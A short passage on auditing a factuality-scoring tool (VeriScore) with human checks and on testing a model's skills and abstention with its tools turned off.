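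People then need to check a sample without seeing the automatic labels. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two researchers did this for 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so an audit of accepted claims alone would have greatly overstated its reliability. Auditors should also read whole answers beside the drafts, since a list of claims can't show what the model left out.

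The remaining tests cover skills the tool never scored, such as creative writing, following instructions, mathematics and code, which is checked with hidden tests. Researchers should also test the model with its tools switched off, once when it may decline and once when it has to guess. A model that declines more often than before has become more cautious if its guesses are still as accurate, but has lost knowledge if they are less accurate.
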